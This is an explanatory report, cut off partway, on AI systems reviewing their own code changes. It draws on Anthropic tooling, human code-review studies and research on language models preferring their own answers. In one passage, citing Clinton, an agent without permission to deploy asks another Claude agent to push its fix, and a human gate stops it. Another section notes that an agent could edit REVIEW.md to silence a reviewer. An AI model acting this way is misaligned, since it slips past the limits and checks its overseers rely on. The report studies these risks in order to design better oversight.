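# When an AI system may review its own proposed modifications

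## What does it mean for an AI system to review its own modifications?

An AI system reviews its own modifications when the model that wrote a change, whether to ordinary software or to part of the system itself, also judges whether the change should take effect. The question has become practical because language models now do much of the world's programming. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) puts Claude's share at about 90% for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, so Claude writes most of the software it uses to edit code.

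AI systems have started to review changes as well as write them. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Ship, a set of agents (models that open files, edit them and run commands without a person directing each step). These agents review and repair proposed changes, and can also approve them. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reported the company's warning that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

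In this report, a change's author is the person or model that wrote it, and its reviewer is the person or model that judges it before it takes effect. In self-review, the author and reviewer are the same person or model.

### One change, from proposal to release

*Models should verify each other*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives a typical example. A program serves many client companies and keeps recent results in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each result is stored under a label called a key. If the key contains only a user number, user 7 at one company and user 7 at another share an entry, and one may see the other's data. A programmer asks an agent to fix the key. The agent edits a file, adds a test, runs all the tests and reports that the fix is correct.

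At this point the agent has produced a diff, a list of the lines it removed and added. The software that customers use has not changed. To change it, the author opens a pull request, a request to merge the diff into the main copy of the code, with a page where others can comment. Automated tests run on the altered code (continuous integration, or CI), and a reviewer reads the diff and reports findings. In the slides, the reviewer finds that entries from two companies still collide, cites the lines, and asks the author to include the company's identifier in the key and add a test with two companies. The author fixes the problem or disputes the finding with evidence. After approval, the diff is merged, and the new version later goes out to users. If the new version proves bad, the team can return to an earlier one, which is called a rollback.

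For Claude Code the path is longer. As Wang describes it, Claude runs the tests before a pull request exists, and a second agent reads the diff without the earlier conversation. Once the request is open, CI runs, several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks for security problems. A classifier that sorts changes by risk then determines whether zero, one or two people must approve. Anthropic's employees use the merged change before the public gets it. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but it is a result for the whole path. A better code-writing model would also lower the revert rate, and the rate leaves out faults that nobody has noticed.

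It matters a lot whether a review can stop a change from taking effect or only give advice. A check that can stop a change is called a gate. The two kinds of check can look alike on the screen. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes both in one product. Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, now gives an opinion on whether each pull request it reviews is ready, but that opinion has no effect on merging. If an administrator turns on a setting that is off by default, Copilot can also submit an approval that counts toward the number the project requires.

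Anthropic's managed review service is advisory by default. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, its findings neither approve nor block a pull request, and the check always ends with a neutral result, even if the review crashes. A team that wants to block merges based on the number of serious findings has to write its own script. The approval component of Claude Ship can block merges, but Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists several ways around it. The check blocks a merge only where the team has marked it as required. A rule that lets Claude approve does not by itself start a review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed.

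Instructions to a model are only advice. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that diagnosed failures and could write up a fix but had no permission to deploy one. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that it is better to set boundaries on access and actions than to rely on what a model has been told.

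### Four things a system may modify

Most changes are to ordinary software and do not affect how the model itself works. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's systems by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. A bad fix of this kind harms the software's users but does not change how the model reviews the next fix.

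A system may also modify its own harness, the software around a model: its tools, instructions, memory and permissions. Claude Code starts its work by reading CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* advises teams to add a correction to that file when a review flags the same mistake a second time. The correction changes how the system behaves in every later session, though the model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its output) stay the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental agent, goes much further and rewrites its own code.

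Training data and weights are a third target. A model would modify its own training if it wrote examples for its next version to learn from, or changed the program that does the training. In a milder form of this that is already routine, Claude changes how another model trains, and people choose the checks in advance. With each release, Anthropic gives Claude the code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026.

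Finally, a system may modify the tests and rules that judge it. Anthropic's review service takes its instructions from a file called REVIEW.md, in which a team can list folders where the reviewer should report nothing. If an agent added the folder with the faulty cache code to that list, the reviewer would stop reporting the fault even though it was still there. Some tools refuse to commit changes to such files. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) notes that the command `/ship`, which opens a pull request and looks after it, will not commit changes to REVIEW.md, CLAUDE.md or two folders of configuration files, so a person has to commit those by hand.

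The four categories overlap. For example, the review service also reads CLAUDE.md, so one new line in that file can change both what the author writes and what the reviewer flags.

### How far the reviewer stands from the author

"The AI reviewed it" can describe quite different arrangements. From least separate to most:

- The model gives its verdict in the same reply in which it writes the change.
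- The verdict comes later in the same conversation, with the author's reasoning still in view. Clinton describes a security plugin that works this way, suggesting improvements while Claude writes.
- A fresh session does the review: a new run of the same model that sees the change but not the conversation in which it arose.
- Another model from the same developer reviews, say Anthropic's Opus on a change by Anthropic's Sonnet. The weights differ, though the two probably share much of their training.
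- Another developer's model reviews. The UT Austin slides have Claude check the work of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the reverse.
- A person reviews.

Even moving the review from the same conversation to a fresh session makes a difference. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often fail to report risky or incorrect actions when they judge those actions right after producing them than when a user presents the same actions in a new context.

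People who run such systems disagree about how much a fresh session helps. Clinton writes that narrow review agents with separate context windows (the text a model has in front of it) do not share biases and blind spots. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) objects that if Claude has a blind spot, five copies of Claude have it too. paddo's reasoning seems right, at least where the agents run on one model, because a separate context removes the shared conversation but not the shared training. However, paddo's evidence is thin. In 51 cases a model from another developer reviewed a change after Claude had, and in 29 it found a serious bug, but some of the code had changed between the two reviews, and there was no comparison with a second review by Claude.

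The list also leaves out what the reviewer is given to read. A model from another developer is less independent than its name suggests if it receives the author's full transcript and a request to agree with the diagnosis. Product names are also a poor guide to independence. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) reports that, since August 2026, Copilot can automatically review pull requests that its own coding agent wrote, but the shared brand does not show whether the same model did both jobs.

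### When a review is a formality

Whether a review protects against bad changes is a matter of three numbers. Let *b* be the share of proposed changes that are bad. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of bad changes that the reviewer accepts, and *f* the false-rejection rate, the share of good changes that the reviewer rejects. Then a fraction *bm* of all proposals is bad and gets through, and a fraction (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) is good and gets through, so

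bad share among accepted changes = *bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

Take 1,000 changes, 100 of them bad, and a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Of the 900 good changes, 855 pass. The rest depends on the miss rate:

| Miss rate | Bad changes accepted | Bad share among accepted | Good changes among all rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95 | 10.0% | 45 of 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 9.5% | 45 of 55 |
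| 30% | 30 | 3.4% | 45 of 115 |

Without review, 10% of accepted changes would be bad. A reviewer who misses 90% of bad changes lowers that share to 9.5%, and about four in five of the changes that reviewer rejects are good. A reviewer who misses 30% of bad changes lowers the share to 3.4%.

Review multiplies the ratio of bad to good changes by *m* / (1 − *f*), the rate at which bad changes pass divided by the rate at which good ones pass. If bad changes pass almost as often as good ones, this factor is close to 1 and the review is a formality. If the factor is above 1, the review does harm because it raises the proportion of bad changes among those accepted. In the example, the factor is 0.95 at a miss rate of 90% and 0.32 at a miss rate of 30%.

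An approval rate by itself is weak evidence of how well reviewers separate good actions from bad ones. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users of Kiro, a coding tool that asks permission before certain actions, granted 97.1% of those requests in a sample week. If 2.9% of the actions were bad, users who refused only the bad ones would produce the same rate as users who refused 2.9% of requests at random. Human code review can also be superficial. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that customers told the company many pull requests get a skim instead of a close reading.

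Real miss rates are hard to measure because someone has to know which changes were bad. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service and found that automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of them. The miss rate was therefore about two thirds, but these bugs were a hard sample because the engineers and checks of the time had already missed all of them. If the same rate held for all bad changes in the example above, the bad share would drop from 10% to 7.2%.

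When review is only advisory, the miss rate should include bad changes that the reviewer flagged but nobody fixed. Suppose a reviewer flags 70 of 100 bad changes and the author wrongly dismisses half of those flags. Then 65 bad changes go through, the 30 that the reviewer missed plus the 35 that the author dismissed. Self-review can have this problem. With the `/ship` command that Osmani describes, for example, the author's side decides which review findings are valid and fixes those.

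The number of changes also matters. By Wang's figures, Anthropic's main code repository took in more than 30,000 changes a day in September 2026, up from about 2,500 in May. If 1% of 30,000 daily proposals were bad (an invented rate) and review missed 30% of those, about 90 bad changes would get through every day.

### Why an author misses a fault

Authors miss their own faults for at least three reasons, and the cache example can show each.

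One kind of error is a slip, where the author knows that the company's identifier belongs in the key but leaves it out in one of several places where the program builds the key. The author's understanding is correct, so a second reading has a fair chance of finding the error, and a test that covers that place will find it. Even a review in the same conversation can help.

A misunderstanding is harder to catch by rereading. If the author wrongly believes that user numbers are unique across all companies, the faulty key will look right every time, and the author's own test will probably include only one company. UT Austin describes two ways this happens to models. The original diagnosis anchors the second review, and models from the same family repeat the same blind spot. A fresh session addresses the anchoring but not the blind spot, which a different model or a person is more likely to catch.

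Sometimes the reviewer's main problem is a missing document. In an example from Anthropic, an insurer's web page fetches its data again each time it redraws. The code looks harmless to a reviewer who hasn't read the project's written plan, which requires the page to store the data because the older system behind it allows only 50 requests a second. The same model with the plan would probably review this code better than a different model without it.

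The remaining reason is that the author may have an interest in approval. A programmer with a deadline has one. A model can have one too, whether or not it feels anything, because training or instructions that favour finished tasks can push its verdicts toward "done". UT Austin also warns that a helpful tone drifts toward approval. More careful reading does not solve this, because the author may detect the fault and pass the change anyway. It helps to take the decision away from the author, either with a test that the author can neither see nor edit, or by requiring approval that only someone else can give. To enforce such approval, Anthropic advises teams to require it from named people for every part of the code, and to keep those people's login credentials away from the agents.

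## How well do programmers find defects in their own code?

Programmers in a training course who logged every defect they found caught roughly half of their coding mistakes by rereading their own work. It is harder to say whether a second person would have caught more, because most of the evidence on this is correlational. The studies date from 2006 to 2020, and all of them are about people.

### What authors find with a checklist

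In the Personal Software Process (PSP), programmers record each defect and the stages of work in which they made and removed it. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (Vallespir and Nichols, 2016) analyses the records of 92 engineers who took PSP courses between October 2005 and January 2010. It covers the last three of eight exercises, when the engineers were using the complete method. Each engineer designed a program, reviewed their own design, wrote the code, reviewed their own code, compiled it and ran unit tests, which check small parts of a program.

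These reviews take much more work than a quick reread. Each engineer keeps a checklist of the kinds of defect they tend to make and searches the whole program for one kind at a time. Vallespir and Nichols recommend reading from paper, at no more than 200 lines an hour, after a break of between an hour and a day. Without a long enough break, authors may see what they expect to see, but if they wait too long they may forget what they meant.

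The engineers found most of their defects before they ran any tests:

| Stage in which the author found the defect | Design defects | Coding defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design review | 53.4% | – |
| Writing the code | 9.6% | – |
| Code review | 8.9% | 62.0% |
| Compiling | 2.5% | 16.6% |
| Unit tests | 25.7% | 21.4% |

These percentages overstate how well the reviews worked, because the records stop at the unit tests and leave out defects that nobody had found by then. Vallespir and Nichols assume that the tests found half of the defects that reached them. In that case, about 21 more coding defects escaped for every 100 on record, and the code review caught 62 out of 121, or 51%. The share of design defects caught in the design review falls from 53% to 42.5%. Vallespir and Nichols also cite industry data in which unit tests find only about 30% of defects. At that rate, the code review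 would have caught about 41% of coding defects, and the design review about 33% of design defects.

The miss rate for coding defects was therefore between 49% and 59%, counted per defect and not per change. Such a review is far from perfect, but it still catches about half of the coding defects.

The same records also suggest that programmers are worse at finding design defects in their own code than coding defects. Code review caught only about 14% of the design defects still present when it began, compared with 51% of the coding defects (both figures assume that unit tests find half). The comparison is a little unfair, because the design review had already removed the easier design defects. But the gap is what one would expect if programmers catch slips more easily than misunderstandings, since they see no mismatch when their code follows a mistaken design.

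The engineers also spent less time per defect in code review than in unit testing. On average, they needed 1.9 minutes to find and fix a coding defect during code review and 14.4 minutes during unit testing, though these were different defects and the ones that reached testing may have been harder. When Vallespir and Nichols counted all the time spent in each stage, the relative difference was much smaller, at about 28 minutes per defect in code review and 39 in unit testing.

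None of these figures is a reliable estimate for professional work. The exercises were small enough to finish in an afternoon, the engineers were still learning the method, and they often ran only the minimum set of tests. They also reviewed their code before compiling it, so a compiler or a modern editor would presumably have reported some of the defects they caught. No colleague reviewed the same programs, so the study can't show whether a second person would have done better.

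### Changes that a second person reviewed

In 2015 Bavota and Russo, in *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, compared reviewed and unreviewed changes in three open-source projects: part of Android, the office suite LibreOffice, and the numerical computing program Scilab. They collected about 87,000 commits, or saved sets of changes. A commit counted as reviewed only if someone other than its author had reviewed it in Gerrit, the projects' review system. To find the commits that had introduced bugs, Bavota and Russo took the lines that later bug fixes changed and traced each one back to the commit that had last altered it.

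Unreviewed commits introduced bugs more often in all three projects. The paper reports this as an odds ratio, which is the odds that an unreviewed commit introduced a bug divided by the same odds for a reviewed commit. The last column recalculates it from the paper's own counts:

| Project | Unreviewed commits that introduced a bug | Reviewed commits that introduced a bug | Odds ratio as printed | Odds ratio from the counts |
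| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Android | 8,322 of 31,761 (26%) | 81 of 1,602 (5%) | 3.98 | 6.67 |
| LibreOffice | 2,547 of 45,763 (6%) | 147 of 5,337 (3%) | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Scilab | 15 of 134 (11%) | 129 of 2,499 (5%) | 2.20 | 2.32 |

The paper's Android numbers are inconsistent. The printed counts give an odds ratio of 6.67 and imply that 26% of unreviewed commits introduced bugs, but the paper reports 3.98 and 17%. A share of 17% would give an odds ratio close to 4, so the mistake is probably in the printed counts. With either set of numbers, unreviewed commits were more likely to introduce bugs than reviewed ones.

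A more serious problem is that "unreviewed" may not mean that nobody reviewed the commit. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) had dropped Android and LibreOffice from their own study, *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, because they could link only 2% and 14% of the changes, respectively, to a review. Some of the other changes may have been reviewed outside Gerrit. If the missing links were random, they would make review look less useful than it is. But the unlinked commits may also have differed from the linked ones, for example because they came in bulk from another team's code. Scilab has reviews for about 95% of its commits, but that leaves only 15 bug-introducing commits in the unreviewed group.

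Commit size could also matter, since the tracing method is more likely to attribute a bug to a large commit. In Android, the unreviewed commits were larger, with a median of 1,731 affected lines against 1,155 for reviewed commits, so size may explain part of the gap. In LibreOffice and Scilab, the reviewed commits were larger and still introduced fewer bugs, so size is an unlikely explanation there.

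Even with perfect labels, the study would compare changes that a second person reviewed with changes that may have had no review. It doesn't compare a colleague's review with a careful review by the author.

### Changes that only their author approved

McIntosh and colleagues came closer to measuring self-review. Gerrit records who approved each change, so they could calculate the share of changes in each component (a directory of code) that only the author had approved. They tested whether this share helped explain how many defects the project fixed in the six months after a release. They controlled for other predictors of defects, such as the component's size, its earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it.

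The analysis covered only components where every change had a recorded review. That left about 1,200 components in each of two releases of Qt, a framework for building applications, and 125 in one release of ITK, a toolkit for image analysis.

In Qt 5.0.0, McIntosh and colleagues' model predicted five additional defects in components where authors alone had approved 84% or more of the changes. Only about one component in twenty had that many defects. However, the estimate is for a hypothetical component with median values on every other measure, and the researchers rounded all predictions up, so a prediction of 4.1 would also appear as five. Self-approval was a significant predictor in Qt 5.0.0 but not in the other two releases, which included the next version, Qt 5.1.0.

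A lack of discussion was a more consistent warning sign. In all three releases, components had more defects when more of their changes had gone in without a comment from a teammate. One explanation is that a colleague who approves a change without comment often hasn't examined it closely, so the approval adds little to the author's own judgment. The measure is crude, though, because a simple and correct change may not need comments.

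*A Study of the Quality-Impacting Practices of Modern Code Review*, by Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues, repeated the analysis in 2016 on a smartphone system at Sony Mobile with about 20,000 commits by about 1,000 authors. The final model included self-verification, where the author is the only person who tests a change and marks it as working, but not self-approval or a lack of discussion. Each additional self-verified commit was associated with about 2% higher odds that the component would have a defect after release. Because the measure is the number of self-verified commits rather than their share of all commits, it may partly reflect how often a component was changed.

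In interviews at the company, four out of five teams said that when authors test their own changes, their point of view can bias the test. Authors can check that a feature does what they intended, but they are badly placed to imagine uses that they did not intend. They tested their own changes anyway, because releases were close and a colleague would have needed the right equipment and expertise. One engineer defended the practice, saying that understanding the component from the hardware up made him or her the right person to test it.

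Evidence from Sony Mobile also offers some support for self-review. Components had fewer defects when the size of a change varied more between its successive versions, a rough measure of how much work went into improving it. Authors often made such revisions before any reviewer had responded. Two engineers said they reread their code in the web browser because it looks different there than in their editor, which helps them catch easy mistakes.

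### Why the correlations don't show the cause

None of these projects randomly selected which changes a second person would review. Programmers may approve their own work mainly in old or neglected code that few colleagues know, and such code may have more defects no matter who reviews it. McIntosh and colleagues found a likely example in several Qt components that existed only for compatibility with the previous version. More than 90% of changes to these components had no discussion, perhaps because the team had shifted its attention to newer features.

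Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, examined how much the results depend on background factors like these. They reran a version of the McIntosh analysis that allows for nonlinear relationships, first on the original Qt data and then on several releases of the Chrome browser. Self-approval had little effect in Qt. Removing every review measure from the model reduced the share of variation it explained only from 62% to 61% for Qt 5.0 and from 66% to 64% for Qt 5.1. The effects of individual review measures also changed from release to release and depended heavily on which other variables were in the model.

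Krutauz and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram showing which measures depend directly on others. It contained no direct link between review and defects after release. Instead, changes without discussion tended to occur in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more.

A second reviewer may still be useful. Years of poor review may be one reason a file has had so many defects. If so, a model that controls for earlier defects also removes part of the effect of review. The data can't separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the code's condition.

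An experiment could answer this better by giving authors and their colleagues the same code, checklist and amount of time, and comparing which defects each group found. The defects would have to be real mistakes by those authors, because an author is not especially likely to miss a fault that an experimenter planted. None of the studies described here did this. The PSP study covers authors reviewing their own code but has no colleagues to compare them with, and the studies of open-source projects and Sony Mobile don't record how many defects a reviewer could have found.

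### Tests that can only confirm

One reason to expect programmers to find fewer defects in their own code than their colleagues would is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief instead of evidence that could refute it. In *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing*, Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010) measured this bias in 60 employees of four companies and 28 graduate students, using two kinds of puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason.

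In the first puzzle, the participant learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and proposes other sets of three numbers to discover the rule. In Wason's original version, the rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit, so the person becomes more confident in the wrong rule. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it also fits the real rule.

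The second puzzle has four cards that show D, K, 3 and 7. The participant must pick the cards to turn over to check the claim that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would disprove the claim. Choosing the 3 instead of the 7 is tempting, but nothing on the back of the 3 could disprove the claim.

Programmers can make the same mistake when they test software. Testing the faulty cache key with many users from one company is like trying 20, 22, 24, because every test passes and none could have revealed the fault.

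Years of experience in testing or development did not correlate significantly with how well people tested their hypotheses. The students did better than the employees on the written puzzles, including those about software, and Calikli and colleagues think that training in logic and critical thinking explains this. That is plausible, but students and employees differ in many other ways, and the employees may have been under more pressure at the time.

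The evidence that this bias leads to defects is very thin, as it comes from five developers. One developer gave up on the number puzzle and had defects in 86% of his or her files, compared with between 0% and 38% for the other four. Yet the two developers with the lowest defect rates scored worse than that developer at eliminating wrong hypotheses. Calikli and colleagues report a direct correlation between bias and defects, but write that they need more data for statistically significant results.

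The study also didn't test whether people are more biased about their own code than about other people's. A colleague who expects a change to work can also choose weak tests. Authors are a concern because they nearly always expect their change to work, since otherwise they wouldn't have submitted it.

### When the author explains the change first

An author can influence a review even when someone else does it. Smart Bear Software, which sells a code review tool, studied its use at Cisco Systems and described the results in an article on CM Crossroads. The study covered 2,500 reviews involving 50 developers over ten months, ending in 2006. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had written notes beforehand to guide reviewers through the change, and the reviewers found hardly any defects.

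Smart Bear considered two opposite readings. Authors may have found their own mistakes while explaining the code and fixed them before the review began. Or the notes may have made reviewers less critical. If a note marks where the code calls a function, a reviewer may check that the call is there without asking whether the code should make it.

To decide between the two readings, Smart Bear read a random sample of 300 of the roughly 375 reviews with author's notes (15% of 2,500). It favoured the first reading, because many reviewers argued with the notes or considered effects elsewhere in the code. This is decent evidence that the reviewers were still thinking, although Smart Bear had a tool to sell. It is weaker evidence that the authors had found the missing defects. Testing that would require comparing the code before and after the author wrote the notes. It is also possible that more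 careful programmers write more notes and make fewer mistakes to begin with.

Without knowing which interpretation is right, a team can ask the author to write an explanation and have the reviewer form a view of the code before reading the explanation. This lets the team benefit if the first interpretation is right and guards against the second.

### Which human causes could carry over to a model

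Misunderstandings could easily also affect models when they review their own code, because misunderstandings don't depend on tiredness or pride. The low catch rate for design defects in the PSP records is a reason to look for this weakness in models, though it doesn't show how common the weakness is in them.

PSP checklists rely on programmers' tendency to repeat the same errors. Models probably have this tendency too. If so, a checklist based on a model's past errors should help it, and one list could serve every session because they all run on the same weights. However, Vallespir and Nichols suspect that people also learn from reviewing their own mistakes and make fewer of them later. A model's weights don't change when it reviews a diff, so the lesson is lost unless someone adds it to the model's instructions or training.

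A break helps people review their own code because their memory of writing it fades while their understanding of the project mostly remains. Waiting an hour does nothing for a model that still has the same conversation in its context. A fresh session removes the conversation, but it also removes the author's intentions unless someone passes them on. Whether to pass them on is the same choice that arose in the Cisco study, because the author's explanation can inform the reviewer or bias it.

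Other human causes have no close equivalent in a model. A model does not get tired after an hour, which is when Smart Bear advises people to stop reviewing. The PSP limit of 200 lines an hour was also set for human readers. Engineers at Sony Mobile tested their own work because of a staffing problem, which a team of models can avoid by starting another session to do the review. Deadlines and pride don't affect a model the way they affect a person, although its training may still favour approval.

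The benefits of a second person may not carry over to a second session of the same model. A colleague has a different education, has worked on different projects and knows different things about the code. A fresh session has the same training as the session that wrote the change, so any support the human studies give for using a second reviewer applies more to a person or a different model than to that fresh session.

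## Do language models prefer their own work to better work by others?

Language models sometimes choose their own wrong answer over another model's right one. In the experiments below, some models did so in more than half of the cases where that was possible. However, much of this error seems to occur because the model can't solve the problem, since it often chooses other models' wrong answers too. The studies of programmers lacked this kind of comparison, but with models, researchers can remove the names, present a model's own work and someone else's under the same conditions, and count how often it picks each.

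### Recognition or familiarity

An early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), had GPT-4 and two weaker models judge news summaries written by themselves and others. It tested for self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own output over another's. In one version, the models scored one summary at a time from 1 to 5. GPT-4 showed self-preference if, for example, it gave its own summary a 3 and Claude 2's summary of the same article a 2. GPT-4 was much better than the other two models at recognising its own summaries. The better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text, and training that improved recognition also increased the preference.

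Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a simpler explanation. They found that models favour text to which they assign a high probability, whoever wrote it. A model usually assigns a high probability to its own output, so it can favour that output without recognising it. If this is right, hiding the author's name from a reviewer won't remove the bias.

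### A strong model may be right to pick itself

News summaries have no answer key, so when a model prefers its own, it is hard to tell bias from good judgment. Suppose two models attempt many problems, and we keep the 100 that exactly one of them solved. The stronger model solved 80 and the weaker one 20. If the stronger model judges all 100 pairs correctly, it will pick its own answer 80% of the time.

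Now suppose the model picks its own answer in 76 of the 80 cases where that answer is right, and in 9 of the 20 where it is wrong. The 76 choices are legitimate self-preference because the model's own answer was better, and the other 9 are harmful self-preference. When the model picks its own answer, the choice is legitimate about 89% of the time (76 of 85), but when its answer is wrong, it still picks it 45% of the time (9 of 20). The model looks reliable if a study reports only the first figure and badly biased if it reports only the second.

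Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured both on tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and short programming tasks checked by running the code. The judges were 11 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each compared its own answers with those of seven other models, including GPT-4o, and could declare a tie. Judges saw every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. If a judge picked a different winner each time, the result was a tie.

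When the strongest models preferred their own answer, it was usually correct. Among pairs with only one right answer, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B were correct in about 97% of the cases where they chose their own answer in mathematics, and in 81% to 89% on factual questions and programming. The share was much lower for some small models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, at 33% on factual questions. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, and the correlation was highest for programming, at 0.90.

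The results were much worse when the judge's own answer was wrong. When Qwen2.5-72B answered incorrectly and its competitor answered correctly, Qwen still chose its own answer in 86% of cases in mathematics, 73% on factual questions and 63% in programming.

Chen and colleagues report that this harmful preference was greater in stronger models. They suggest overconfidence as the reason but did not test it. Selection could also explain the trend, because a strong model gets few problems wrong, and those are likely to be ones where the wrong answer is unusually convincing to it. In mathematics, the trend comes largely from the Qwen models, while the Llama models stay between 30% and 39% whatever their size. In programming, which is closest to code review, Chen and colleagues found only a weak trend.

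The exact percentages need some caution because some of the paper's results conflict. According to the mathematics results for Qwen2.5-72B against Phi-3.5, Qwen2.5-72B was right every time it chose its own answer, but it also chose its own answer every time that answer was wrong. Under the paper's definitions, these can't both be true of the same verdicts. The averages also give each competitor equal weight, so a few problems against a weak model count as much as many against GPT-4o.

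In the tests described so far, the judge had to give its verdict immediately, as a single letter. When Chen and colleagues let models reason first, harmful preference in mathematics fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34% to 21% for Llama-3.3-70B. Related models trained to reason at length usually did better still, with 17% and 18%. But these were different models judging their own answers, so the longer reasoning may not account for all of the further drop. On factual questions the gain could be small. Reasoning reduced harmful preference only from 48% to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B.

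### Would any wrong answer have done?

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) raises a serious objection to such figures. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, in which case it would often choose the wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

Their control tests this directly. They take a problem that the judge got wrong and record the probability that it votes for its own wrong answer over a competitor's right one. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and record the probability again. They count only the difference as self-preference. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54% and for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 34%, a difference of about 20 percentage points.

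Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, including those by Chen and by Panickssery, on a total of 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. A statistically significant preference remained in about half of the combinations of model and task. The effect reversed for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on news summaries, where this line of research began. Both were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's.

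The average hides large differences between models. These are the results for three of the judges on Chen's tasks:

| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer | Wrong answers tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 33% | −5 points | 129 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual questions | 36% | 0 points | 145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 30% | 1 point | 107 |
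| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21% | −4 points | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65% | 23 points | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Programming | 39% | 9 points | 63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54% | 20 points | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62% | 19 points | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Programming | 26% | 10 points | 45 |

The probabilities differ from Chen's percentages partly because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities instead of counting its final verdicts. Almost none of the small Llama model's measured preference remains, but between 31% and 40% of Qwen2.5-72B's does, as does about a third of Llama-3.3-70B's on factual questions. Today's coding models are much stronger than any of these, so the results for the larger models are probably more relevant, though those models made few errors to test.

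The control may also subtract too much. If models favour the output of models similar to themselves, another model's wrong answer could benefit from the same bias, and the subtraction would hide that bias. Separately, one wrong answer may be more convincing than the other. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by keeping only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, and the results were consistent but less precise.

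I would expect the objection to change the explanation of these errors more than the number of bad changes that get through.

 

A model that misunderstands what the cache key needs to include will probably accept the faulty version from any author. The reviewer misses bad changes just as often whether the cause is self-preference or the misunderstanding. A team usually needs to know whether a different reviewer would do better on the same change, but the control shows whether the same reviewer would do better on another author's bad change.

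With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models. Reasoning can still be worthwhile if it helps the reviewer solve the problem, because that reduces errors of every kind.

### Changing the judge from the inside

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the bias without retraining the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes numbers called activations. The researchers added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations of one layer. One way to find such a vector is to take the average activations for cases where the model judged fairly and subtract the average for cases where it wrongly chose its own work. The other is to adjust the vector step by step until it makes the fair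 verdict more likely.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a majority vote of three other models determined which summary was better. Three of the four steering vectors reversed 97% of Llama's unjustified choices of its own summary. A prompt that warned the model about the bias reversed none.

The same three vectors also reversed 47% to 93% of the choices in which the model had rightly preferred its own summary. Suppose a judge picks its own summary 100 times and is wrong in 40 of them. A vector that reverses 97% of the wrong choices and 87% of the right ones, as one of the three did, would leave about 53 errors instead of 40. The vector that reversed the fewest right choices would leave about 29, but it also reversed half of the verdicts in which the model had rightly chosen GPT-3.5's summary.

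Further training on examples of good and bad verdicts was gentler, correcting 49% of the unjustified choices and reversing only about one in ten of the correct verdicts. None of this work used the later control, so some of the "bias" it removed may have been ordinary error. The work also covers only one small model and one task, so it is a weak basis for changing a code reviewer.

### Newer models on professional work

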